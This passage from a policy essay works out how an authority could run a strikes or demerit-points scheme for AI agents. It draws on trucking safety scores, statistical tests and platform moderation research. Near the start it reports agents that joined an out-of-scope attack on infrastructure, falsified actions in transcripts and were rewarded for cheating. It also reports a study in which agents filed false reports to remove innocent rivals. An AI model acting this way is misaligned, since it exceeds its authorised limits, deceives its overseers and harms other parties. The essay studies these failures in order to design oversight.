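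If the authority records the attack as one incident, it should still grade the attack as more serious than a break-in by a single agent. The severity grade can reflect the number of agents and the damage they did, so the authority doesn't need to count the attack more than once.

The cause lies partly in the model and partly in how OpenAI ran the tests. The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted by Governance Intelligence, rightly said that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests, and says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that customers use. Cools also said that the AI had followed its instructions,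 but METR found that the instructions allowed only one specific method and that agents joined the attack knowing it was out of scope. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating. Most of the demerit points should therefore go to OpenAI as the developer. Suspending the research model would have achieved little, because the company had already deactivated it.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that in some cases went unnoticed for a while. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that an agent had falsified. The falsified actions that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI also set the period investigated and could redact non-public information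 from the report. An authority can't spend this much on investigating a late timber order, but it can compare the agent's log with records the agent can't access, such as the supplier's emails and the bank's payment data.

### False reports from rivals

The supplier's records are useful only if the supplier is honest. A rival furniture maker would also benefit if the authority suspended the purchasing agent just before Christmas, and the rival's agents might think of reporting that agent without being told to.

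In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulated settings. In the first, marketing agents posted on social media and competed for users' votes. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and users chose the better answer. In the third, fishing agents shared a lake whose stock could collapse if they caught too much. Each setting had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report others for breaking them. An agent removed from the simulation could not earn anything further.

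Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad ones in four ways. One group had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the three settings. The other groups were prompted to win at all costs, with or without encouragement to misuse the reports. The three settings and four kinds of bad agent made 12 combinations, and each simulation lasted 15 rounds.

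At first, any report removed its target immediately. The specially trained agents worked out that they could use this to remove innocent competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the social media and chatbot settings, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because a rival that overfished reduced their catch. This suggests that they reported whichever agents they would benefit from removing.

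Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms, scoring each by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score | First or second place, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The target is out at once | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
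| Checked | A small language model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's record, and a check follows once they add up to enough | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, but each false report costs the reporter more than the last | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

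EscRepVote, the version with escalating penalties, was the most reliable mechanism, coming first in four combinations, second in seven and third in one. Backfire came first in five, mainly those where the prompts encouraged agents to abuse the reports. But it did worse than random removal against the specially trained chatbots, because it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

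EscRepVote gives each reporter a reliability score:

*ρ* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of the reporter's past reports that proved valid and *f* is the number that proved false. The starting values *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 give a newcomer some credit, and the penalty factor *k* is 3. A new reporter starts with a score of 2/3 (0.67). One false report adds 3 to the denominator, which lowers the score to 2/6 (0.33). A second adds another 6 and lowers it to 2/12 (0.17). To get back to 0.67, the reporter needs six valid reports after one false report, or 18 after two.

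A check starts when the scores of the reports against an agent add up to 0.67. One report from a newcomer is enough, but two are needed if the reporters have each filed one false report before. Escalating penalties for false reports also make it hard to hide them among true ones. A rival that files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 0.67 or above could include 100 false ones if true and false reports counted equally, 42 if every false report counted three times, and only nine with escalating penalties.

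Honest reporters can also end up with low scores under this formula, because anyone who makes mistakes at a steady rate eventually falls close to zero, however low the rate. A large online marketplace that was right 95% of the time would fall below the starting score after about 120 reports and to about 0.20 after 1,000, close to the score of a newcomer with two false reports and no valid ones. An authority would need to let old mistakes expire, as demerit points do, and to treat deliberate lies differently from errors.

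Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their settings are simplified, that real agents are not simply good or bad, and that a clever attacker might deceive the language model that checks the reports. Their calculations cover a single reporter with a fixed strategy, so they don't show what would happen if several rivals coordinated their reports. All five mechanisms removed an agent after one confirmed violation, and penalties escalated only for false reporters, so the experiment doesn't show whether escalating points would improve the behaviour of agents that break rules.

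The results still suggest that the authority should check a report before it imposes a sanction, keep a record of how reliable each reporter has been, and avoid punishing a reporter for a single mistake. It would then still consider a report from a small supplier with no history, but would require others to support a report from a competitor that had already made several false ones.

An authority can test its own judgement by giving a sample of closed files to a second team that doesn't know the first team's findings. If the teams often disagree about the cause or severity, agents are getting different points for the same conduct depending on who handles the file. A large share of files with no established cause suggests that logs are missing. If most rejected reports come from the accused agent's competitors, companies are using the scheme to attack each other.

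## Setting points and thresholds

The authority must also decide how many verified incidents justify a suspension. A fixed number doesn't work when some agents do far more tasks than others. Suppose agent A answers customers for a large online retailer. It does 5 million tasks a day and causes two incidents per million. Agent B places orders for a small wholesaler. It does 10,000 tasks a month and causes 200 incidents per million. Agent A averages ten incidents a day, so it would collect three strikes in about seven hours. Agent B averages two a month, so it would take about six weeks, even though each of its tasks is 100 times as likely to cause an incident.

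A higher limit would not help. With a limit of 300 strikes, A would last a month and B more than twelve years. The authority therefore has to divide incidents by exposure and set its threshold on the resulting rate. This ranks the two agents correctly, but a rate measured over a limited number of tasks also depends on luck.

### How luck affects a rate

Suppose the authority allows two incidents per million tasks and checks each model version after every million tasks. A version that just meets this standard will average two incidents per check, but it will sometimes have none and sometimes five. If every task has the same small chance of going wrong, and one incident doesn't make another more likely, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count:

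*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

Here *m* is the average number of incidents per check, *k* is the number that occur, *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*. With an average of two, the version has no incidents in 14% of checks, one in 27%, two in 27%, three in 18%, and seven or more in only 0.45%. A version with three times the allowed rate averages six incidents per check, so its count is often no higher than a compliant version could reach by chance.

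| Suspend at | Compliant version suspended, per check | Compliant version suspended at least once in twelve checks | Version three times worse missed, per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 99% | 6% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 48% | 29% |
| 7 or more | 0.45% | 5% | 61% |
| 9 or more | 0.02% | 0.3% | 85% |

None of these thresholds keeps both errors low, because a million tasks produce too few incidents to tell the two versions apart. With ten million tasks per check, the compliant version averages 20 incidents and the worse one 60. A threshold of 33 incidents would then suspend the compliant version in less than 0.5% of checks and miss the worse one in less than 0.01%.

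Agent A does ten million tasks in two days, but agent B would need 83 years. The authority can still catch B because its incident rate is so far above the limit. An agent that met the standard would have a 0.02% chance of two or more incidents in 10,000 tasks, which is about B's monthly volume, whereas B has two or more in 59% of months. A small deployment with only three times the permitted incident rate is harder to catch. At B's volume, it would cause one incident about every 17 months, compared with one every 50 months for a compliant deployment. No threshold could separate the two in a reasonable time, so the authority would have to combine the records of all deployments that use the same model version.

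These figures also depend on incidents being independent, which they often aren't among copies of the same software. If every fault caused two incidents at once, a compliant version would reach seven incidents in 1.9% of checks instead of 0.45%. This is another reason to record incidents with the same cause as one, as with the attack on Hugging Face.

### Checking after every incident

The more often the authority checks an agent, the more likely it is to suspend that agent wrongly by chance. Agent A does a million tasks about every five hours, so the authority would check it five times a day. Agent A meets the standard exactly, but with a 0.45% chance of error at each check, it would be wrongly suspended about once every 44 days.

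A sequential test solves this problem, because its error rate holds however often the authority looks at the data. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War so that inspectors could stop testing a batch of goods as soon as the result was clear. For an AI agent, the test would compare two explanations of its record: that it has the allowed rate of two incidents per million tasks, or that it has three times that rate. The authority keeps a running score:

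score = 1.1 × incidents − 4 × millions of tasks

Each incident adds 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, to the agent's score, because an incident is three times as likely at the higher rate. Every million tasks subtracts 4, the difference between the six incidents expected at the higher rate and the two expected at the allowed rate. The authority suspends the agent when the score reaches 3, roughly the natural logarithm of 20. At that score, the agent's record is about 20 times as probable under the higher rate as under the allowed one. A compliant agent has at most about a 5% chance of ever reaching it.

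Three incidents in the first 75,000 tasks would be enough for a suspension, as would four in the first 350,000. Agent B would therefore be suspended at its third incident, after about six weeks. Agent A's score would fall by about nine points a day despite its ten daily incidents. A version with three times the allowed incident rate would be suspended after 1.3 million tasks on average. If the authority instead checked once per million tasks and suspended at seven incidents, the average would be 2.5 million.

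A 5% error rate is still high for an authority that supervises hundreds of versions. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6.9 would cut the rate to 0.1%, but the authority would then need about 2.8 million tasks to catch the version that is three times worse. It could use both thresholds, restricting a version at 3 and suspending it at 6.9.

Another weakness of the score is that a long good record builds up credit. After ten million tasks at the allowed rate, an agent's score would be around −18. If someone then changed its instructions and its incident rate tripled, it could do another eight million tasks before the authority suspended it. The usual remedy is to stop the score from falling below zero. Every agent will then eventually reach the suspension line by chance, so the authority has to set the line high enough to make this rare.

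### The American system for trucking firms

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking and bus firms in the United States, has adjusted for both exposure and severity since 2010. According to FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), it uses roadside inspections and crash reports to score each firm in seven categories, such as unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and past crashes. The formula for unsafe driving is:

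score = sum of (severity weight × time weight) / (average number of vehicles × utilisation factor)

The severity weight runs from 1 to 10. The time weight is 3 for violations in the past six months, 2 for those six to twelve months old, and 1 for those one to two years old. The utilisation factor gives firms credit for driving more miles per vehicle.

Suppose a firm has 20 tractor-trailers that each drive 120,000 miles a year, which gives a utilisation factor of 1.3. Inspectors recorded a violation with a weight of 10 three months ago, one with a weight of 1 eight months ago and one with a weight of 5 fifteen months ago. Multiplying these by time weights of 3, 2 and 1 gives a total of 30 + 2 + 5 = 37, and dividing by 20 × 1.3 = 26 gives a score of about 1.4. For most other categories, FMCSA divides by the number of relevant inspections instead, so a firm isn't penalised just because inspectors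 stop its trucks often.

FMCSA then ranks the firm against others with a similar number of incidents or inspections, on a scale from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). For unsafe driving, it flags an ordinary freight firm at 65, a carrier of hazardous materials at 60 and a passenger carrier at 50. The limits are stricter for hazardous materials and passenger carriers because their crashes tend to have worse consequences. An authority for AI agents could likewise allow a lower incident rate for agents that make payments than for those that draft emails.

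A high score leads to a warning letter, an investigation or closer monitoring, rather than suspension. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that FMCSA had sent 24,126 warning letters in the 2012 financial year but had ordered only 855 firms to stop operating because of an unsatisfactory safety rating. FMCSA had to investigate a firm on site before giving it that rating.

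The scores identify more dangerous firms. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) reports 2.69 crashes per 100 vehicles for firms that FMCSA had not flagged in any category, 4.26 for firms flagged in one, and 7.17 for firms flagged in five or more. Firms flagged for unqualified drivers crashed less often than average, but this was not true among tractor-trailer firms that carry goods for hire. These figures are group averages, and GAO found that outside studies showed a weaker link between the scores and individual firms' crash risk.

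Ranking helps FMCSA decide where to send its investigators, but it would be a poor basis for automatic suspension. If every trucking firm halved its violations, about the same number would still rank above the 65th percentile, and if they all got worse together, FMCSA would flag hardly any more of them. Similarly, a shared fault in a popular AI model could worsen thousands of agent deployments at once without changing their ranking. A suspension threshold should therefore be a fixed violation rate.

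Both approaches need an accurate measure of exposure. Trucking firms report most of their own mileage, and reporting more miles can improve their safety scores. FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) reports a warning from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, that this could encourage firms to exaggerate. A deployer could similarly inflate its task count by splitting one purchase into ten "tasks". The authority should define a task by its result, such as an order that a supplier accepted, and compare the deployer's count with the model host's logs.

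### Severity weights

Severity weights stop a hundred trivial incidents from counting for more than a few dangerous ones. In FMCSA's system, reckless driving has a weight of 10 and illegal parking a weight of 1. Choosing good weights requires evidence about which violations lead to crashes, but most violations are too rare to provide it. GAO examined about 750 regulations and found that, for 593 of them, fewer than 1% of firms had a violation over two years. Only two regulations had a substantial and reliable link to crashes in all of its tests.

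FMCSA later came to a similar view and in November 2024 approved a switch to weights of 1 or 2. It had found that recording a violation mattered more than giving it a customised weight, because badly run firms tend to have many violations of all kinds. Several industry groups objected that two levels would make it hard to distinguish minor violations from serious ones.

The agency's crash figures support the simpler scale, but less strongly than the agency suggests. Firms flagged under the new weights had 6.95 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with a national rate of 5.00. Firms flagged under the complete overhaul had 7.77, which FMCSA puts at 10% above the current system. That implies a rate of about 7.1 for the current system, so the new weights alone seem to identify crash-prone firms about as well as the old ones. If two levels work as well as ten, there is little reason to debate whether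 an incident deserves a 6 or a 7.

Large weights for serious incidents also make a score vary more by chance. Suppose a version averages two incidents per million tasks and one incident in ten is serious. If all incidents count the same, the standard deviation of the total is 71% of the average. It rises to 73% if serious incidents count double, but to 123% if they count ten times as much. An authority that wants to treat serious incidents very differently should test their rate separately instead of adding them to the same total.

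The 2024 overhaul also combines 959 violations into 116 groups, so that a firm no longer scores worse because an inspector described one defect in three ways. The National Academies' *New Report Finds FMCSA's Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound* (2017) had recommended going further and adopting item response theory. This statistical method would use a firm's pattern of violations to estimate its commitment to safety, which can't be observed directly. FMCSA rejected the method as too complex and not accurate enough at finding the firms that needed attention. The American Trucking Associations agreed, partly because it wanted a method that people could easily explain to drivers and firms. A points system for AI agents should also be easy to explain, so that a deployer can work out how close it is to suspension.

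None of these changes had taken effect by June 2026. FMCSA's May revision only added 19 violations and reworded 11 others, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still listed the overhaul as upcoming.

### When incidents expire

FMCSA's time weights make violations count less as they age. A violation with a severity weight of 5 adds 15 to the total for six months, then 10, then 5, and disappears after two years. This gradual decline avoids the sudden relief that Quebec drivers got when their points lapsed. The 2024 overhaul would also stop ranking a firm in most categories if inspectors had found no relevant violation in the past 12 months. Two safety groups objected that some firms would go unranked only because nobody had inspected them.

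In a scheme based on rates, old tasks have to expire with old incidents. If an authority removed incidents after a year but kept counting every task since the agent's launch, the rate would fall even if the agent never improved. FMCSA avoids this in the categories it measures by inspections, because it gives inspections the same time weights as violations.

With the sequential score, expiry depends on the number of tasks completed instead of time. About 275,000 tasks without another incident cancel out one incident. Agent A completes that many in 80 minutes, but agent B needs more than two years. The difference is fair as a measure of risk, since B's incident is much stronger evidence of a high incident rate. It could still seem harsh to the wholesaler, which has no way to clear its record faster.

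Time alone is a weaker reason to clear an AI agent's record than a driver's. A driver may mature in two years, but a model version with the same weights, instructions and tools will probably repeat its mistakes. An authority could reasonably keep an incident on record while its cause remains, and reduce the points for it early if the developer shows it has fixed the fault.

### Small firms and sparse data

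Rates can work badly for small operators, as they have in trucking. About two-thirds of the firms that GAO studied had fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors rarely checked many of these firms. Among firms with a score for unsafe driving, those with fewer than 20 vehicles were more than three times as likely as larger ones to exceed the threshold, according to CCJ's *GAO report criticizes CSA scoring, calls for changes*.

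Chance alone would produce such a pattern, although some small firms may also be more dangerous. Suppose 100 deployments each do 100,000 tasks a year and all have the same true rate of two incidents per million tasks. About 18 of them will have at least one incident in a year, which gives them a measured rate of at least ten per million. A deployment that does ten million tasks at the same true rate will almost never have a measured rate above four per million. The deployments with the worst measured rates would all be small ones that had been unlucky.

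FMCSA's main protection is a minimum amount of data. It ranks a firm for unsafe driving only after at least three inspections have found such violations. GAO considered the minimums too low. The Department of Transportation replied, as FMCSA later told Congress, that the much stricter level GAO had tested would limit the use of safety data. According to the National Academies, even under FMCSA's lower minimums only 39% of active firms had enough data for a score, although those firms ran 82% of the vehicles. The firms without enough data include new ones and what GAO calls "chameleon" carriers, which re-register to hide their past.

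Peer groups were also meant to help, but they can make a firm's ranking jump even if its driving hasn't changed. FMCSA compares a tractor-trailer firm with eight inspections that found unsafe driving to firms that had three to eight. After a ninth, it moves the firm to a group with 9 to 21. The overhaul replaces the groups with a sliding scale, which a small truckers' association welcomed as protection against "radical jumps". An authority for AI agents should also avoid such jumps. The sequential score avoids them because it takes account of every task and sets no minimum, although a small deployment may wait years for a clear result.

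Differences in detection can also distort rates. The American Trucking Associations complained that scores often reflect where a firm operates, because some states inspect and cite trucks more than others. FMCSA tested an adjustment for this and concluded that it would not help find dangerous firms. The differences could be larger among AI agents, since one deployer may log every failed order while another keeps no records.

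### Severe incidents and total harm

Some incidents are too serious for the authority to wait until it can estimate a rate. Suppose it tolerates one deletion of a company's entire database per 100 million tasks. To be 95% sure that an agent met this standard, the authority would have to observe about 300 million tasks without one, which would take Agent B 2,500 years.

FMCSA handles such cases by classing some violations as acute, meaning serious enough to require immediate correction. One example is using a driver who the firm knows has tested positive for drugs. If investigators find a single acute violation, FMCSA flags the firm for 12 months, whatever its ranking.

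An authority for AI agents needs a similar trigger that applies regardless of exposure, but suspension should not be automatic. Agent A does about 1.8 billion tasks a year, so it could delete 18 databases in that time and still meet the standard. Every deletion should trigger an immediate investigation and a restriction on the tool involved. The authority should also suspend the agent if it can't rule out another deletion soon or if the restriction doesn't remove the danger.

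Rates also don't show the total harm that a very large system does. Agent A causes about 3,650 incidents a year and agent B causes 24, so anyone who wants to reduce the number of victims should start with A. Similarly, GAO notes that adjusting for exposure makes trucking firms comparable, but that firms that drive more are involved in more crashes and may pose more risk overall.

As with Waymo's cars, suspending agent A could cause more harm than it prevents, but one repair could prevent thousands of incidents. The authority could therefore set a separate limit on the yearly total of incidents, weighted by severity. If an agent exceeded that limit, its developer and deployer would have to look for the most common causes and fix those they could. An agent with a low incident rate would keep running while they did so.

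### Penalties for trading algorithms

Stock exchanges already apply a rate rule to software. Trading algorithms can burden an exchange's systems by sending and cancelling huge numbers of orders without buying or selling much. Indian exchanges therefore penalise the trading firm, rather than the algorithm, when its algorithms have a high order-to-trade ratio (orders per completed trade). The exchange sees both the orders and the trades, so unlike FMCSA, it doesn't have to trust the firm's own figure for exposure.

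SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), a circular from India's securities regulator, changed which orders count towards the ratio, effective 6 April. Orders within 0.75% of the last traded price were already exempt, presumably because they could realistically lead to a trade. For options on shares, orders are now exempt if they are within 40% or 20 rupees of the last traded price, whichever range is larger. An order for an option that last traded at 100 rupees is exempt between 60 and 140 rupees. For an option that last traded at 10 rupees, 40% is only four rupees, so the 20-rupee minimum applies.

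SEBI also exempted the algorithms of designated market makers when they are making markets, which means continually offering to buy and sell so that others can trade. This work requires sending many orders that nobody accepts. Similarly, an agent that tests a company's security would trigger far more alarms than one that orders timber, so an authority should compare it with other security agents or not count alarms from authorised tests. Such exemptions need clear limits, because every firm would like its own agent to qualify.

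SEBI's rule shows that a regulator can apply rate-based penalties to software, but the circular contains no evidence that the penalties reduce excessive orders. Counting orders is also much easier than deciding whether an agent caused harm.

Badly chosen thresholds should show up in the authority's suspension records. If investigators often find no fault in suspended versions, and those versions do equally well afterwards without a repair, the threshold is too low or the checks are too frequent. If almost all suspended deployments are very small, the authority is probably punishing bad luck. If most of the harm comes from agents that never approach the threshold, the allowed rate is too high or the scheme needs a stricter limit on total harm.

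## Warnings and escalating strikes: the evidence from online platforms

Most incidents will fall well short of the threshold for suspension, but the authority must still decide how to respond to them. Online platforms usually give a warning for a first violation and impose increasingly long restrictions for later ones. Researchers have compared some users who received these sanctions with similar users who did not.

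### How YouTube and Meta count strikes

YouTube adopted its current sequence of penalties in 2019: a warning, a one-week freeze, a two-week freeze and then termination. Before that, a first strike for an uploaded video stopped the channel from live streaming for 90 days. According to YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, creators complained that the penalty didn't match the source of the strike, so the company introduced one set of penalties for all strikes.

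YouTube's warning originally stayed on a channel permanently. Creators can now take a short training course on the policy they broke, and YouTube lifts the warning if they don't break the same policy in the following 90 days. If they do, they get a strike. If they break a different policy, they get another warning. YouTube also tells creators what it removed, which policy the content violated and what they can do next.

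Facebook used to move quickly to 30-day posting bans. Its owner, Meta, changed this in February 2023 after calls for more proportionate penalties from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Bickert (2023), in *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, explains that Meta sometimes punished people by mistake, for instance for joking to a friend "I'm on my way to kidnap you". Long bans had also made persistent offenders harder to spot and sometimes kept them on the site longer, presumably because they couldn't collect strikes while banned from posting.

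Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike on Facebook now brings a warning, and strikes two to six block particular features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time. The seventh strike brings a one-day ban on posting, the eighth a three-day ban, the ninth a seven-day ban, and the tenth and any later strikes a 30-day ban each. Meta eventually disables accounts that keep violating its policies. For violations of its most serious policies, it can add restrictions from the first strike or remove the account immediately.

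Meta has since let users remove a first strike by completing a short exercise about the rule they broke. It offered this option first to creators, then to Facebook and Instagram users generally (*Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies*, 2024). If a creator breaks another rule within a year, Meta issues a warning that the creator can't remove.

About 2.6 million Facebook users started the exercise between January and April 2025, and more than 2.1 million finished it, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025). Nearly half of survey respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. Respondents had an obvious reason to give these answers. Meta didn't report how many participants broke the rules again.

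The Oversight Board still found serious gaps in June 2026. Its *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice shown a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable the account permanently. But Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and those restrictions only blocked live streaming, while the threats were in ordinary posts.

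Instagram had no penalty between losing access to live video and losing the account. The Oversight Board argued that a temporary ban on posting would be more likely to change behaviour. This is plausible, but the Board cited no data. It also found that the 30-day ban applied at five strikes according to one Meta page and at ten according to another. Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out general principles instead of formal recommendations.

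### What the companies' figures leave out

Both companies say their warnings work. In 2019, YouTube reported that 94% of those who received a first strike never got a second. It later reported in *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* that more than 80% of warned creators never violate a policy again. Meta reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes don't break the rules in the next 60 days, and Bickert concludes from this that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation.

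YouTube's figures show that up to 20% of people reoffended after a warning, compared with only 6% after the strikes that warnings replaced. The difference is more likely to be because the company counted different things or had become better at detecting violations than because warnings work worse. Neither figure comes with a comparison group of rule-breakers who weren't sanctioned, so many of the people who didn't reoffend after a warning might have stopped anyway, just as drivers tend to improve after a bad spell.

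*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) shows how large that group could be. It studied Facebook users with no recent violations whose comments had narrowly escaped deletion. Over the next seven days, Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 further comments per user. So at least 77% of these users had none hidden or deleted, although most had received no warning. More would have reoffended over 60 days, but a figure near 80% is weak evidence that a warning had any effect.

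### Deleting comments and warning their authors

The same study provides good evidence that deletion with a warning does work. Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments above one threshold from most readers, and above a higher threshold it deletes the comment and warns the person who wrote it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used 412 million comments from the summer of 2022 to compare people whose comments scored just above and just below each threshold, much as Gehrsitz compared German drivers on either side of the 365-day limit.

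Deleting a user's comment with a warning reduced the number of their later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by about half in the first week, or 0.12 per user. The reduction was still there after four weeks. These users also posted about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but this effect faded, and they went back to commenting while breaking fewer rules. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on the user's behaviour.

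For a second recent violation, Facebook added a 24-hour suspension. In these cases, deletion reduced violations by 0.11 in the week after the suspension ended, almost the same as for first offenders. The suspension therefore made no obvious difference, although people with two violations may be harder to influence. The study covers only borderline comments, and one author worked for Meta.

Volunteer moderators get similar results. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, moderators remove comments that break the rules and usually ban users temporarily after three removals in six months. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) compared users whose comment had just been removed with users who had broken a rule equally long ago but whose comment was still up. This comparison was possible because about 40% of removals took more than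 two hours.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that removing a comment reduced violations in the user's next one. After a removal, users also swore less and wrote more persuasive comments than before, but the researchers found no evidence that the removals caused these improvements. Violations had been rising before the removed comment, so many users may have written it at their angriest and then calmed down.

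Warnings can also work without a removal. *Short of Suspension* (2021), a preregistered experiment on Twitter, found that warning users of possible suspension reduced their hateful language, at least in the short term.

Filtering what people see is much less effective at changing their behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second, a filter cut users' views of offensive posts by 95%, but they posted as much offensive content as before. The filter applied to each user's own feed, so the trial doesn't show how authors would react to losing their audience. The evidence on authors comes from the hidden Facebook comments.

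### Who sends the notice and what it explains

Explanations seem to help, but the evidence is weaker. In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that users who received a reason for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed, but moderators who explain their decisions may differ in other ways from those who don't.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting without further violations after a notice from a bot than after one from a human moderator or a shared moderators' account. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. The study had no comparison group of unmoderated users, and bots may simply handle easier cases, such as badly formatted titles.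 Still, it suggests that an authority could automate routine notices without making them less effective.

### Longer suspensions on Roblox and Wikipedia

The gaming platform Roblox ran two randomised experiments on suspension length in the summer of 2024. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025), in *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, report that 511,304 users with a first violation in a month were suspended for either one hour or one day. Another 262,745 users with a second violation were suspended for either one day or three. The experiments lasted 26 days.

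| Suspensions compared | Reoffended after the shorter one | Relative reduction with the longer one | Reduction 21 days after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour and one day | 27% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| One day and three days | 47% | 8.1% | 4.6% |

These reductions are small and probably overstate how much users changed their behaviour. Gleason and colleagues counted offences from the start of the suspension, so the totals include time when users were locked out. Compared with a one-day suspension, a three-day suspension removes two more days from a period of at most 26. That is about 8%, which is roughly the whole effect in the second experiment. The lockout was also incomplete, because many players have a second account.

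The longer suspension worked best on first-time violators, cutting their reoffending by 12.6%, compared with 4.4% for users with five or more past violations. Every user in the experiments got some suspension, so the results don't show whether a suspension works better than a warning. All three researchers were affiliated with Roblox.

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) found no significant difference in reoffending between Wikipedia users blocked for up to a day and those blocked for longer. However, 30% of users with long blocks left within a month, compared with 24% of those with short ones. Administrators may give longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide a benefit of longer blocks.

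In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) found that participation in a recovery forum rose after Reddit banned related misogynist communities, but not after it "quarantined" them, a milder restriction. The study was observational and covered one recovery forum, and it concerns leaving a movement rather than obeying a platform's rules.

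### Copyright strikes in France

Copyright law has the longest history of strikes. Since 1998, American law has protected internet providers from damages for their customers' piracy only if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". France went further in 2009 by creating an agency, Hadopi, to run a three-step "graduated response".

Copyright owners monitored peer-to-peer networks, where users share files directly, and reported suspicious internet addresses to Hadopi, which emailed the subscriber. If the agency received another report within six months, it sent a second email and a registered letter. After a third report within a year, it could refer the case to a prosecutor, and a judge could fine the subscriber up to €1,500 and suspend their internet access for up to a month.

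By September 2012 Hadopi had sent about 1.15 million first warnings and 103,000 second ones, and only 340 cases had reached the third step. These numbers may overstate the warnings' success, because they have the same weakness as the companies' figures and because Hadopi could not detect people who had switched from peer-to-peer networks to illegal streaming. A court ordered only one suspension, for 15 days, before the government abolished that penalty in July 2013.

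Two studies from 2014 reached opposite conclusions about the French law. Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen compared iTunes music sales in France with sales in five other European countries. Relative to those countries, French sales rose by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums as people became aware of the law. Sales of rap, a heavily pirated genre, rose more than sales of less pirated genres, as expected if the law caused the increase.

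Arnold, Darmon, Dejean and Pénard surveyed 2,000 French internet users and found that the law had not deterred people from pirating or reduced how much they pirated. In their model, a graduated response might have little effect on people who have never pirated, because the first detection brings only a warning. A higher chance of detection therefore doesn't discourage them from starting. It should make people more careful after they have received a warning, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey either. Some users who knew more pirates had moved to channels that Hadopi did not monitor.

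The studies measured different things, so both could be right. The rise in sales began in 2009, more than a year before Hadopi sent its first email in October 2010, so the warnings themselves can't have caused it. Publicity may have persuaded occasional pirates to buy some music, much as advance publicity helped Spain's points scheme, while committed pirates found other sources. But another change in France alone, such as a faster spread of Apple devices, could have raised iTunes sales. The survey relied on what people admitted. All its respondents also lived under the same law, so it could have missed an effect that was similar for everyone.

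### Cox and its repeat infringers

Whether a company enforces its strikes also depends on its willingness to lose customers. Cox, an American internet provider, had a thirteen-step policy for copyright infringement that began with emails and ended with possible termination. In 2013 and 2014, it received more than 160,000 infringement notices from an agent for Sony and other music companies. In that time, it cut off 32 customers for infringement and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. In one internal message, an employee justified giving a repeat infringer another chance by pointing to the customer's monthly payments.

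A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out that sum in 2024 but still held Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. The Supreme Court reversed that finding in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and that continuing to serve known repeat infringers is not enough to show this intent. The provider must have encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

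The ruling weakens American internet providers' main incentive to enforce copyright strikes, because a provider that isn't liable needs the law's protection less. AI developers would have a similar conflict of interest if they ran a strikes scheme for their own customers. A law that relied on them to run one would have to make enforcement an explicit duty and let an outside body inspect the records.

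### Suspending repeat offenders and repeat accusers

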